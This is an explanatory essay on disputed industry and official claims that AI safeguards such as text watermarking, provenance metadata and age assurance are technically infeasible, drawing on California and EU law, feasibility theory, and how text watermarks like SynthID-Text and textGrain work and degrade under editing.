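# Contested claims of technical infeasibility in AI regulation

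## What a claim of infeasibility is and where it meets the law

An infeasibility claim is a statement, intended to influence a rule, that a safeguard the rule requires is impossible to build or to use in practice. On 11 June 2024, four trade groups led by the technology association TechNet (2024) made such a claim in a letter to the chair of the California senate's judiciary committee. They opposed AB 3211, a bill on marking and tracing digital content that covered developers of artificial intelligence (AI), large online platforms and camera makers. One of their reasons was that "platforms cannot watermark text content", meaning that platforms could not build into generated text a pattern that a detector would later find. Two AI developers have since committed to watermarking text in response to a European Union (EU) law. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark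 works* (2026) that future Claude models would watermark their text. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a similar commitment for users in the EU on 5 October, as Bonk (2026) reported in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*.

By definition, an infeasibility claim is meant to influence a rule, which distinguishes it from the research behind it. TechNet cited researchers at the University of Maryland who, it wrote, had broken every watermarking method then available. That finding concerned particular methods, and it became part of an infeasibility claim when trade groups presented it to a senator as a reason to reject a bill. The strength of the claim also varies within the letter. A page before writing "cannot", the groups wrote that text watermarking was "still in its infancy" and the requirement therefore "nearly impossible to comply with". "Cannot" is harder to reconcile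 with what came later than the earlier wording, since a technology can mature in two years without anyone having been wrong at the start.

Companies and their associations are the most obvious source of such claims, since they would pay for the safeguard, but others make them too. Civil liberties groups argue that no method of checking age is accurate without being intrusive. Courts rule on claims of infeasibility when someone challenges a statute or pleads infeasibility as a defence. Officials also make these claims. The European Commission reported in its guidance on the EU's marking rule that it had found no single technique good enough to meet the law's standards, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. In April 2026, four months before Anthropic's announcement, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer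 Protection described watermarking in *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) as a technology "in its infancy", the same word the trade groups had used, and wrote that progress on standards for images and video had not made it clear how to watermark text.

The committee's position illustrates information asymmetry, in which the regulated company knows more than the regulator about what its systems can do and at what cost. The asymmetry is rarely total. Anthropic's method is a version of one that Google DeepMind had published in the journal *Nature* in 2024, so anyone in Sacramento could have read about it. But an outsider could not easily learn how well the method would work in another company's products, or what it would cost there. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay on which proposals for AI regulation are workable, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues think this gap is a good target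 for regulation. They would start with measures such as compulsory reporting when AI systems cause harm.

A successful claim of infeasibility can stop a bill, which is what the four groups wanted for AB 3211. In the short term, they preferred a duty to tell consumers when content came from AI, with watermarking left until the technology had matured. Opponents who cannot stop a bill may still narrow it. In July 2025, another California bill, AB 853, prohibited large platforms outright from stripping provenance data (information about a file's origin and history) from content, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025). The version that became law in October, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), prohibits this only when the platform acts knowingly and only to the extent that keeping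 the data is feasible. It also omits an earlier ban on tools designed mainly to remove hidden marks.

AB 853 also delayed the start of the California AI Transparency Act, which requires large developers to mark generated images, video and audio, from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy organisation. In the EU, marking duties began on the same day, but a late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). These concessions do not by themselves show that arguments about feasibility succeeded. Industry associations opposed AB 853, but legislators also narrow and delay bills because of cost, bad drafting or ordinary bargaining.

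### Five disputed safeguards

A text watermark is a pattern in the generated words themselves, which a detector with the right key can find. EU law now requires providers to mark generated text, while California requires marking only for images, video and audio. People disagree mainly about how much editing a watermark can survive and how often a detector will wrongly flag unmarked text.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it was changed. The open industry standard for such records is C2PA, which users see under the name Content Credentials. One company can write the record, but it is of little use to the public unless the other companies that handle the file keep and display it.

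Deletion from trained models becomes an issue when a person wants their data erased, or an author wants a work withdrawn, after a developer has trained on it. Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the effect of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. A developer may instead use output suppression, which stops a system from showing information that its model may still contain.

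Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range, whether by checking documents, estimating from a face or inferring from behaviour. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New California AI Laws* by the law firm Pillsbury. The usual objection to age checks is that they are either unreliable or need too much personal information. In TechNet's letter, the groups raised a similar objection about content, writing that verifying who had created it without requiring personal information was "simply not possible".

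California's AB 2013 imposes a modest demand about training data. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a description of the data they trained on, as CADE reports in *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*. A more ambitious demand is training-data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused a model to produce a given output. A developer might easily provide the description but be quite unable to do the attribution.

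### Feasibility clauses

Before a law passes, an infeasibility claim is an argument about what the law should be, and legislators may weigh it or ignore it. The claim can still matter afterwards if the law contains a feasibility clause, which limits a duty to what is technically feasible or to what is reasonable at the state of the art. A company that has not done something can then argue that it was infeasible, and a regulator or court has to decide whether that is true in order to judge compliance. How much the company gains from winning depends on which part of the duty the clause limits, and this varies considerably between laws.

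Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. In the current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 50*, the first sentence of the duty requires providers to ensure that outputs carry a machine-readable mark and that others can detect them as artificial. This sentence has no feasibility clause. The second requires marks to be effective, reliable, hard to destroy and usable across different systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also take into account what each type of content allows, "the costs of implementation" and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". On this wording, a provider that can show that text watermarks do not survive rewriting can argue for a less robust mark, but not for leaving its text unmarked.

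The Commission itself found that no single marking technique is good enough, but providers still have to mark content. They must combine several techniques, such as metadata and a watermark, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Elsewhere officials have settled the argument in advance by limiting what must be marked. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that source code and short strings of characters fall outside the marking duty. Critics also feared that watermarking would make the writing worse in short passages. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with the major providers, the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes),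 or roughly 150 words, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Providers therefore no longer have to argue about feasibility for each short reply.

The EU's privacy law gives companies less room of a similar kind. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The feasibility clause in its second paragraph covers only the duty to inform other controllers, meaning organisations that decide why and how to use the data. A controller that has made someone's data public and must erase them must also take "reasonable steps", "taking account of available technology and the cost of implementation", to tell other controllers that the person has asked them to erase their links and copies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission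 explains the phrase in the same context in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

The first paragraph of Article 17 requires the controller to erase data "without undue delay" once one of the listed grounds applies, with no qualification for technology or cost. A later exception for archiving and research uses the word "impossible", but it applies when erasing the data would make the research impossible, not when the erasure itself is impossible. A developer that says it cannot remove one person's data from a trained model therefore gains nothing from Article 17(2), even if the claim is true. It needs a different argument, for instance that the model does not contain personal data in the legal sense.

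California's rule for platforms is the most favorable of the three to a company with a good infeasibility claim. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly remove system provenance data from content, but the ban applies only "to the extent technically feasible". System provenance data is information about the device or AI system behind a file, or about the file's authenticity, that does not point to a particular user. The rule covers only data that follows a widely adopted standard. Because the feasibility clause limits the ban itself, a platform has no duty to keep the data where doing so is infeasible. Similar wording applies to camera makers, whose duty begins in 2028. The state's rule for AI developers is closer to the EU's. Developers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio in any case, and feasibility affects how hard that mark must be to remove. In April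 2026 the Assembly committee proposed extending the platform rule to files that users download, without changing the feasibility wording. The governor signed the bill, AB 2713, on 30 September after further amendments in the Senate, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026).

Under a clause like California's, how far the duty reaches depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose a platform says that its video compression system cannot preserve provenance data. If that is right, the platform may go on losing the data without violating the rule. If it is wrong, and the platform knows what its system is doing, it owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The outcome depends on a fact about video processing that the platform's engineers are much better placed to know than the attorney general is, so it matters who has to prove it.

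Whether compliance is feasible can also change while the law stays the same. If a supplier releases a compression tool that keeps the data, the platform's claim of infeasibility weakens. Cost may matter as well, though the laws treat it differently. The EU's clause mentions cost, while California's platform rule refers only to what is technically feasible, which leaves room to argue over whether a fix that works but is very expensive counts as feasible.

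The EU's phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" gives some guidance, since it refers to what people in the field accept. TechNet had objected that a similar phrase in AB 3211, "state-of-the-art techniques", had no legal meaning. But a method that works inside one company, and that the company has told nobody about, is hard to describe as generally acknowledged. Read literally, the EU's clause lets the company that knows most about what is feasible limit its own duty by not disclosing what it knows, at least until a competitor publishes.

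## What "infeasible" can mean

TechNet's statement that platforms "cannot watermark text content" is too vague to test. It could mean a watermark that lasts only until someone rewrites a sentence or one that survives a week's work by a skilled programmer, and testing one would reveal little about the other. An infeasibility claim is testable only if it specifies the safeguard, the performance it must reach, the opponent it must withstand, who must act, the most it may cost, and the date by which it must work.

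Political philosophers often call each other's theories infeasible, and some have studied what that means. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith asks who "we" are and what the deadline is. A fruit-pickers' union can bring in a vineyard's grapes before they spoil, but one person alone cannot. She measures feasibility as the probability of the outcome given the best action open to the agent, P(O | max A), assuming that the agent tries. She also considers a yes-or-no version, in which any probability above zero counts as feasible, but thinks it too weak to be much use in real decisions. It is also too weak for AI safeguards, because almost any watermark or age check works some of the time, so a law has to specify how often they must work.

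Legislators seldom specify which edits a watermark must survive. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 bills and laws on marking AI content, nearly all of them American. Ten mention robustness, meaning how well a mark survives editing or attack, and all ten do so in general terms such as "permanent or unable to be easily removed". But one image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse, so neither is more robust overall. Until a law lists the edits, engineers have no target, and nobody can show that a company is wrong to call the requirement infeasible.

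Vague requirements can also lead to a related claim, that nobody can prove compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects several examples, including the claim that it is impossible to demonstrate that a large language model meets a given specification. A safeguard may work before anyone has agreed how to measure it, so the claim that compliance cannot be shown needs its own evidence.

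Feasibility ratings vary widely in how much they specify. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a policy from one to five, where one means "largely unimplementable with current technology". The scale does not specify an opponent, a responsible party or a budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines its ratings by effort. A "medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce the missing innovation in a year, given political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the report's estimates are given with low confidence, but they are specific enough to be shown wrong.

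### Eight ways to be infeasible

Guha and colleagues say a requirement can be technically infeasible because the technology does not exist, because experts disagree about what a goal such as fairness means technically, or because the available methods sacrifice one value for another. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions has all three problems. Disputes over a particular safeguard require finer distinctions, because different evidence refutes different claims of infeasibility.

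A safeguard can be infeasible because it is provably impossible. Suppose a law requires every output of a language model to carry a hidden date, and a user asks the model for a single vowel. English has five vowel letters, so no technique can make the answer encode more than five different dates. Fábrega and colleagues use a case like this to show that some bills, read literally, require something impossible. To refute such a claim, a critic has to find a mistake in the proof or an assumption that fails where the law applies. For instance, the EU code's 200-token threshold excludes single-vowel answers.

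A determined attacker may defeat a safeguard that works well against everyone else. According to Fábrega and colleagues, every existing watermark for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, is trivial to remove. One successful attack supports such a claim, but refuting it takes repeated failures by capable attackers whose time, tools and knowledge are recorded.

Errors are a separate problem because they occur even without an attacker. A face-based age check may take a 20-year-old for a 17-year-old. If a watermark detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked text, a university that runs it on 10,000 honest essays will flag about 100. Whether that is too many depends on what happens to the students, so a claim that errors make a tool infeasible needs to state a maximum error rate. Measurements below that rate, on the people or texts that the law covers, refute the claim.

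Sometimes "infeasible" means only that a safeguard is not ready yet. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content* explains that the EU's code of practice phases in its requirement that marking systems work across companies because, apart from signed metadata, the necessary methods do not exist yet. A working product before the deadline refutes a claim of this kind, and a prototype weakens it. Such claims also become outdated as the technology improves. The Conversation's *Reining in AI means figuring out which regulation options are feasible* called telling AI content from human content "not currently feasible" and predicted rapid progress in the same sentence.

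Cost can rule out something that is technically simple. Retraining a model from scratch after every deletion request would remove the person's data, but few developers would pay to do it repeatedly. The Conversation's article therefore treats economic feasibility separately. It argues that a developer can certainly train only on public-domain and licensed works, but that this is only partly feasible economically, because richer data make a better product. Yet Adobe advertises its image generator Firefly as trained that way. If a competitor meets a requirement and stays in business, or a cheaper method exists, that is good evidence against a claim that nobody could afford to comply.

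A company may also depend on others. A camera maker can attach a signed provenance record to a photograph, but Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that the record is lost in a screenshot and may be lost on a platform that does not support the C2PA standard. In *Feasibility*, Stemplowska (2016) imagines two people in separate rooms, each facing a thousand numbered buttons, who can save a life only by pressing the same number. They cannot communicate, and she concludes that saving the life is not feasible for them. It would be easy if someone told them both to press 12. A law can coordinate an industry in the same way, so "we cannot do it alone" is a weak answer to a rule that binds everyone whose help the company needs.

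"Infeasible" can also mean that meeting a requirement would conflict with another duty. A provenance record that gives the photographer's name and the time and place of the picture helps viewers but may expose the photographer. Fábrega and colleagues found four bills that require roughly this kind of detail about how content was created, and they warn that such details can be sensitive. The claim of infeasibility is false if a design can satisfy both duties. California attempts such a design with its category of system provenance data, which excludes anything that points to a particular user.

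Finally, a requirement may be infeasible because of an earlier choice. A developer that kept no record of its training data cannot now produce a full list. Lawford-Smith points out that what agents can do later depends partly on what they do now. She cannot speak Portuguese, for example, but she can enrol in a class. Old logs or backups may show that the developer's claim is false. Even if the claim is true, it is no objection to a rule for future models, since the developer can start keeping records today.

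### Able but unwilling

OpenAI developed a text watermark and decided not to deploy it. Fábrega and colleagues report that the company's stated concerns were that even a low false positive rate would be a problem, that the mark would stigmatize legitimate use by non-native speakers, and that people could easily remove it. They also cite a survey in which 30 per cent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its text. The risk of losing customers is a commercial reason not to deploy a watermark, and it should not count as infeasibility.

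Stemplowska distinguishes the unwilling from the unable by asking whether some conceivable incentive would make the agent try and probably succeed. Perhaps no incentive would make most people commit murder, but they are still capable of it, so she adds an allowance for people who refuse because they think an action wrong. She also separates how difficult an action is from how unpleasant or otherwise bad it would be for the agent, and only difficulty bears on feasibility. Cycling a friend from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult, while kissing a frog is easy but disgusting.

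The EU's large fines give companies an incentive to comply. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the watermark it has promised for EU users. The promise is still strong evidence that OpenAI can watermark its text. It is weaker evidence about whether the earlier watermark was good enough, since methods may have improved since then.

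Regulation complicates Stemplowska's division, because legislators may deliberately make cost a limit, as they did in the EU. "Too costly" then means above the legal limit, and a lower cost is merely unwelcome. Customers' reluctance is harder to classify. Lawford-Smith counts other people's reluctance as a constraint, but not the agent's own. If users would leave, "watermark the text and keep every user" may be infeasible even though "watermark the text" is not. But users can leave only if they have an alternative, and Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday point out in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) that a firm that acts alone risks losing users to rivals with unmarked output. A rule that also binds the rivals removes much of that risk, so a survey taken before the rule is poor evidence of what would happen after it.

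### Two imagined laws and a door lock

A law could require AI companies to mark all generated text, including single vowels, so that nobody could remove the mark even with unlimited time. A company that called this infeasible would be right. Giving up quality would not make it feasible either. Fábrega and colleagues observe that a visible image watermark with the greatest possible robustness would blot out the picture.

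A more modest law might require only that the mark survive when a user copies and pastes the text. A pattern in the choice of words would meet this requirement, because the user copies the words themselves. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, reports that Claude's marks can travel with copied text and survive some editing. Provenance metadata would not meet the requirement, because free-form text cannot carry it. For that reason, according to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's code accepts a single layer of marking for such text, where it would otherwise usually require two. A mark hidden in unusual spaces might also fail, because some software tidies spaces automatically. A company could therefore truthfully say that metadata cannot meet the copy-and-paste law, but this would mislead anyone who took it as a claim about marking in general. To make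 compliance testable, the law would still need to specify a minimum text length, a detection rate and a false positive rate.

People often accept imperfect protection. A skilled locksmith can pick an ordinary front-door lock, but householders still fit them because they stop a passer-by who tries the handle and slow down most others. People don't conclude from this that locks are impossible, but a bank still wouldn't rely on a front-door lock for its vault.

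The comparison with locks makes watermarks look stronger than they are in one respect. Picking a lock takes skill every time, but a programmer who works out how to strip a watermark can publish a tool that lets anyone do it without skill. Tests showing that a watermark works against ordinary users therefore need to be repeated whenever someone publishes a new attack.

### Three bad inferences

Opponents of a rule tend to treat evidence that a technical measure is imperfect as evidence that it is impossible. TechNet did this with the Maryland research, which supported only the claim that no watermark then available would stop a capable attacker.

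Supporters also overreach when they treat one firm's success as proof that every firm can follow. Anthropic runs its own models and controls how they choose words, but a small company that builds a writing app on someone else's model generally has no such control, and may have to wait for its supplier to offer a watermark. Guha and colleagues define technical feasibility as requiring "consensus" solutions, so a single working example would not be enough. But under that definition, an industry could keep a safeguard infeasible by declining to agree on it. One firm's success still refutes the claim that nobody can do it, and it puts the burden on the others to explain what they lack.

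A safeguard can also be deployed without being effective, a distinction that regulators and companies may overlook. Nemecek and colleagues generated answers to five prompts with an open Google model and Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, then had GPT-4o write a paraphrase and a summary of each answer. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten rewritten versions. Five prompts are very few, and the scores were so close together that the results depend heavily on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.52 to 0.51 would have caught four of the ten rewrites, but it is unknown how many more false alarms this would have caused.

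The test still shows that a working watermark may reveal little about text that someone has reworked. Nemecek and colleagues worry about symbolic compliance, where a company can install a weak watermark and announce that it has complied because the law sets no numerical thresholds. Users can also misjudge individual texts. *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (Southern, 2026) explains that failing to find a watermark does not show that a text is free of AI.

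### Whether a weak safeguard is worse than none

The most serious objection to accepting imperfect safeguards is that people may trust them too much and end up worse off than with none. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images made participants less likely to believe false claims shown with those images. But it also made them more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims shown with labelled AI images.

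Research on misinformation warnings has found a similar "implied truth effect", in which people find unlabelled items more credible when others carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. A mark that is easy to remove could make matters worse, because people used to seeing honest users' pictures labelled would trust unlabelled ones, including those from which liars had removed the mark.

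This is a good reason to doubt that some labelling rules do any good, but a feasible rule can still be a bad idea. Even a flawless watermark would presumably have had the same side effect in the experiment, because a human-made image rightly carries no AI label. The size of the problem is also uncertain. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found only limited effects beyond perceived accuracy, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment on news articles in which labels made no significant difference to accuracy ratings, credibility or sharing.

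The value of an imperfect detector depends largely on who sees the result. A developer that uses one to keep AI text out of its training data benefits even if it catches only half of that text, and no reader gains false confidence. For public labels, a regulator would need to compare how much people believe false posts of every kind with and without the labels, including posts whose mark has been removed. If the labels increase that belief overall, the regulator should drop them, even if they are easy to provide.

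## Text watermarking: declared impossible, then deployed

When TechNet told a Californian senator in June 2024 that platforms could not watermark text, the basic method for doing so was about two years old. Anthropic traces the approach behind its watermark to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson was a visiting researcher at OpenAI when he publicly described his method in 2023, according to 机器之心's profile of the statistician behind OpenAI's present watermark, *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026).

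### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number determines which one is chosen. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" may be about equally likely after "The weather today was cold and", and few readers will care which one they get. A watermark changes only where the random number comes from. The provider computes it from a secret key and the last few words, using a formula called a pseudorandom function. The resulting numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and words always give the same numbers, so anyone with the key can recompute them later and check whether the text follows them.

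*Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post by the French AI developer Mistral, compares text watermarking to coin tosses. Someone who generates heads and tails from a secret seed can reproduce the sequence later. An ordinary coin would match 12 of those flips only about once in 4,096 attempts, so a match is good evidence that the tosses came from the seed.

Aaronson's scheme turns this idea into a score for each token. *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), describes the steps. For every candidate token, the function produces a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave it. Averaged over all possible keys, this selects each token with probability exactly p, so the watermark doesn't favour any word overall.

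Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half, and the key gives them r = 0.3 and r = 0.8. Squaring these gives 0.09 and 0.64, so the software writes "grey". When a detector later processes "grey" after the same words, it recomputes r = 0.8 and scores the token as −ln(1 − r), which is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. A person writing without the key might as easily have written "overcast", which would have scored about 0.4. The detector adds up the scores for every token. It needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model.

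The words in unmarked text don't depend on the key, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token. When two tokens are equally likely, the watermark selects the one with the larger r, which raises the average score to 1.5. Over 200 such choices, the total score is about 300 for marked text and about 200 for unmarked text. The standard deviation of the unmarked total is the square root of 200, roughly 14, so the gap is about 7 standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance.

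### Why facts and code carry little signal

Most text contains far fewer free choices than that. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.99 and the key gives it a low r of 0.3, while another word has a probability of 0.01 and an r of 0.8. The formula yields about 0.30 for "Mathematica" and 0.8^100, or about two ten-billionths, for the other word. "Mathematica" is therefore chosen almost regardless of the key. This protects accuracy, but the word's r is nearly as random as in unmarked text, so its score again averages close to 1.

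If only 40 of 200 tokens are free choices between two equal options, marked text totals 220 on average, and the gap shrinks to 1.4 standard deviations. To wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of unmarked passages, a detector needs a cut-off of about 234, and would catch roughly one in six of these marked ones. Detection improves slowly with length, because the gap grows in proportion to length while the noise grows with its square root. Doubling the gap in standard deviations therefore takes four times as much text.

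Code has the same difficulty, since changing one term may break a program. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out coding as particularly hard. *EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues) compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks with three levels of freedom in word choice and found that the methods performed inconsistently across the levels. Anthropic expects its watermark to appear in places such as code comments, where the wording is arbitrary.

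Better engineering can't remove this limit entirely. Sander and colleagues show that if a watermark leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged, the evidence it provides at each token can't exceed the entropy, or freedom of choice, that it uses up there. A company would be right to say that, without changing what the model writes, it is infeasible to reliably detect a watermark in a short list of dates.

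### Tournaments and budgets

With a fixed key, Aaronson's scheme always selects the same next word after the same preceding words. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get the same answer, which is a drawback for anyone who wants several drafts to choose from.

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that runs in Gemini and that Anthropic has adapted for Claude, keeps some ordinary randomness by choosing each token through a tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. It then pairs the candidates and scores each one using the key and the preceding words. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, with new scores in each round, and the last one left becomes the next token. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that a token with a probability of 0.94 fills nearly every place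 in the draw and wins whatever its score, while one with a probability of 0.05 wins only when its score happens to be high. The signal in this method, too, therefore depends on the model having more than one plausible next token.

OpenAI's method, textGrain, sets a budget for how much the key may restrict the model's choice of words. 机器之心 gives an example from the company's technical report. After "The morning was", the key sorts six possible words into three groups, one of which contains "cold" and "sunny". The groups' probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the key shifts them to 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27. The software picks a group using the new probabilities, then picks a word within it using the original ones, and writes "cold". Another key would have favoured another group, and averaged over all keys the shifts cancel out. A larger budget allows larger shifts, which make the watermark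 easier to detect but the answers more alike.

Putting a watermark into a product can also cause problems that outsiders may not anticipate. Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The replacement tokens can lose the watermark. Sander and colleagues tested 200-token answers from an open model, with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Detectors found SynthID-Text and textGrain each in 89 per cent of answers. With speculative decoding and a standard set-up, the rates fell to 50 per cent for SynthID-Text and 67 per cent for textGrain. OpenAI's own recipe for textGrain raised its rate to 84 per cent but produced 5 per cent fewer tokens per round. Meta's new method kept 89 per cent at full speed. Meta has an interest in that ranking, but the drop suggests that an engineer in 2024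 could have known that the method worked and still had honest doubts about marking text at scale.

### From the 2024 letters to the 2026 products

In the June 2024 letter, TechNet and its partners used the claim about text to argue that AB 3211's penalties were unjustifiable. The penalties were $1 million or 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. The groups wrote that "platforms cannot watermark text content", and they seem to have meant that the technology did not exist, because the bill covered AI developers as well as platforms and the groups went straight on to say that the technology for audio, images and video was much further along. The statement is true if it refers only to a social network that receives a post written elsewhere, since the network did not choose the words and so cannot put this kind of pattern into them.

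On 4 August 2024 the software developer Willison (2024) discussed a *Wall Street Journal* report about an unreleased OpenAI text watermark, and noted that the company had evidently had working prototypes for a couple of years. According to the internal documents in the report, a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69 per cent thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival did not. Fábrega and colleagues give a stronger version of this finding, in which users would stop using ChatGPT, and do not mention a rival.

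BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* also reports OpenAI's worries about easy removal and non-English speakers. These are serious reasons to doubt that a watermark is worth having, but not that one can be built. The trade groups may not have known about the prototype when they wrote in June, and the senator had little chance of knowing.

On 26 August 2024, TechNet (2024) and the same partners wrote again, to the bill's author, Buffy Wicks. They still opposed AB 3211 and called parts of it infeasible, but they no longer made the claim about text. They now objected to the labelling of everything that users upload and to a requirement for new cameras and other recording devices. This was not necessarily a retraction. The groups thanked Wicks for amendments that had met some of their concerns, so they may have dropped the claim because the bill had changed.

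Later that year Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature*. According to Anthropic, Google served a watermarked model to a portion of Gemini's traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. The differences were not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These results largely resolved the concern that watermarking would make ordinary answers worse.

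*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a European Commission expert study published in May, defined five requirements for such methods and called the existing techniques promising. The EU's code of practice, which followed in June, made imperceptible watermarks a basic requirement, 机器之心 reports. Anthropic signed the code in July and counted about 190 signatories. By August, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed to the rules, according to Information Age.

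Anthropic's watermark was the first of the two new ones. The company marks text worldwide because, it said in August, it did not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. An earlier version of its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed several older models without a text watermark. Anthropic then expected to finish the Amazon cloud part of the rollout by 10 November. By 3 December, a day after the legal transition period for existing systems ended, the company listed text watermarks for all of them. It warned that the mark may be unreliable in six older models when a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

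OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) says that text watermarking and detection "remain early technologies with significant limitations". The trade groups had said much the same in 2024, when they called text watermarking a technology in its infancy, but they were arguing against a legal duty and OpenAI was announcing that it would comply with one. Methods improved in between, but both companies name the EU law as their reason for acting, and the prototype and the Gemini test came well before the law took effect.

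Since 5 October, OpenAI's business customers worldwide have been able to switch on the watermark, which is off by default, for selected models. For ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI promised to mark eligible text in the EU "over the coming weeks" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). On 6 November, the Japanese website Timewell (2026) still described this as "rolling out". Whether OpenAI finished by the 2 December deadline is unconfirmed.

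### How well OpenAI's watermark survives editing

OpenAI's watermark is easier to judge than Anthropic's because OpenAI has published test results, while Anthropic's announcement contains no detection rates. OpenAI's detector was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked passages. On text about psychology, it found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). These figures describe favourable conditions, because the passages were unedited and psychology leaves a writer plenty of freedom in choosing words. Rijo notes that OpenAI called the rates "substantially lower" for content such as mathematics.

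Editing quickly lowers detection rates. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), which includes an interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, reports that the detector found 92 per cent of 400-token texts before any changes, 66 per cent after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17 per cent after they replaced a quarter.

The steep fall makes sense because each token's random number depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the scores of the words that follow. Meta's scheme uses the previous three tokens, so a token keeps its signal only if it and those three all survive. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 32 per cent of positions (0.75^4) remain intact. OpenAI may use a different number of preceding tokens, but similar arithmetic applies.

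*OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026), from the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, concludes that OpenAI is formally complying with a measure it knows to be useless, since anyone who wants to hide a text's origin can swap in synonyms within seconds. The criticism is fair for people who want to hide the origin. Li more or less agrees, and told 樊 that textGrain is useful in practice against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged. Many people do that, and a rule aimed at unedited copying would be feasible for prose of a few hundred words. A rule aimed at deliberate evasion is much harder to meet, especially given the proofs about determined attackers and the open-weight models whose users can switch a watermark off.

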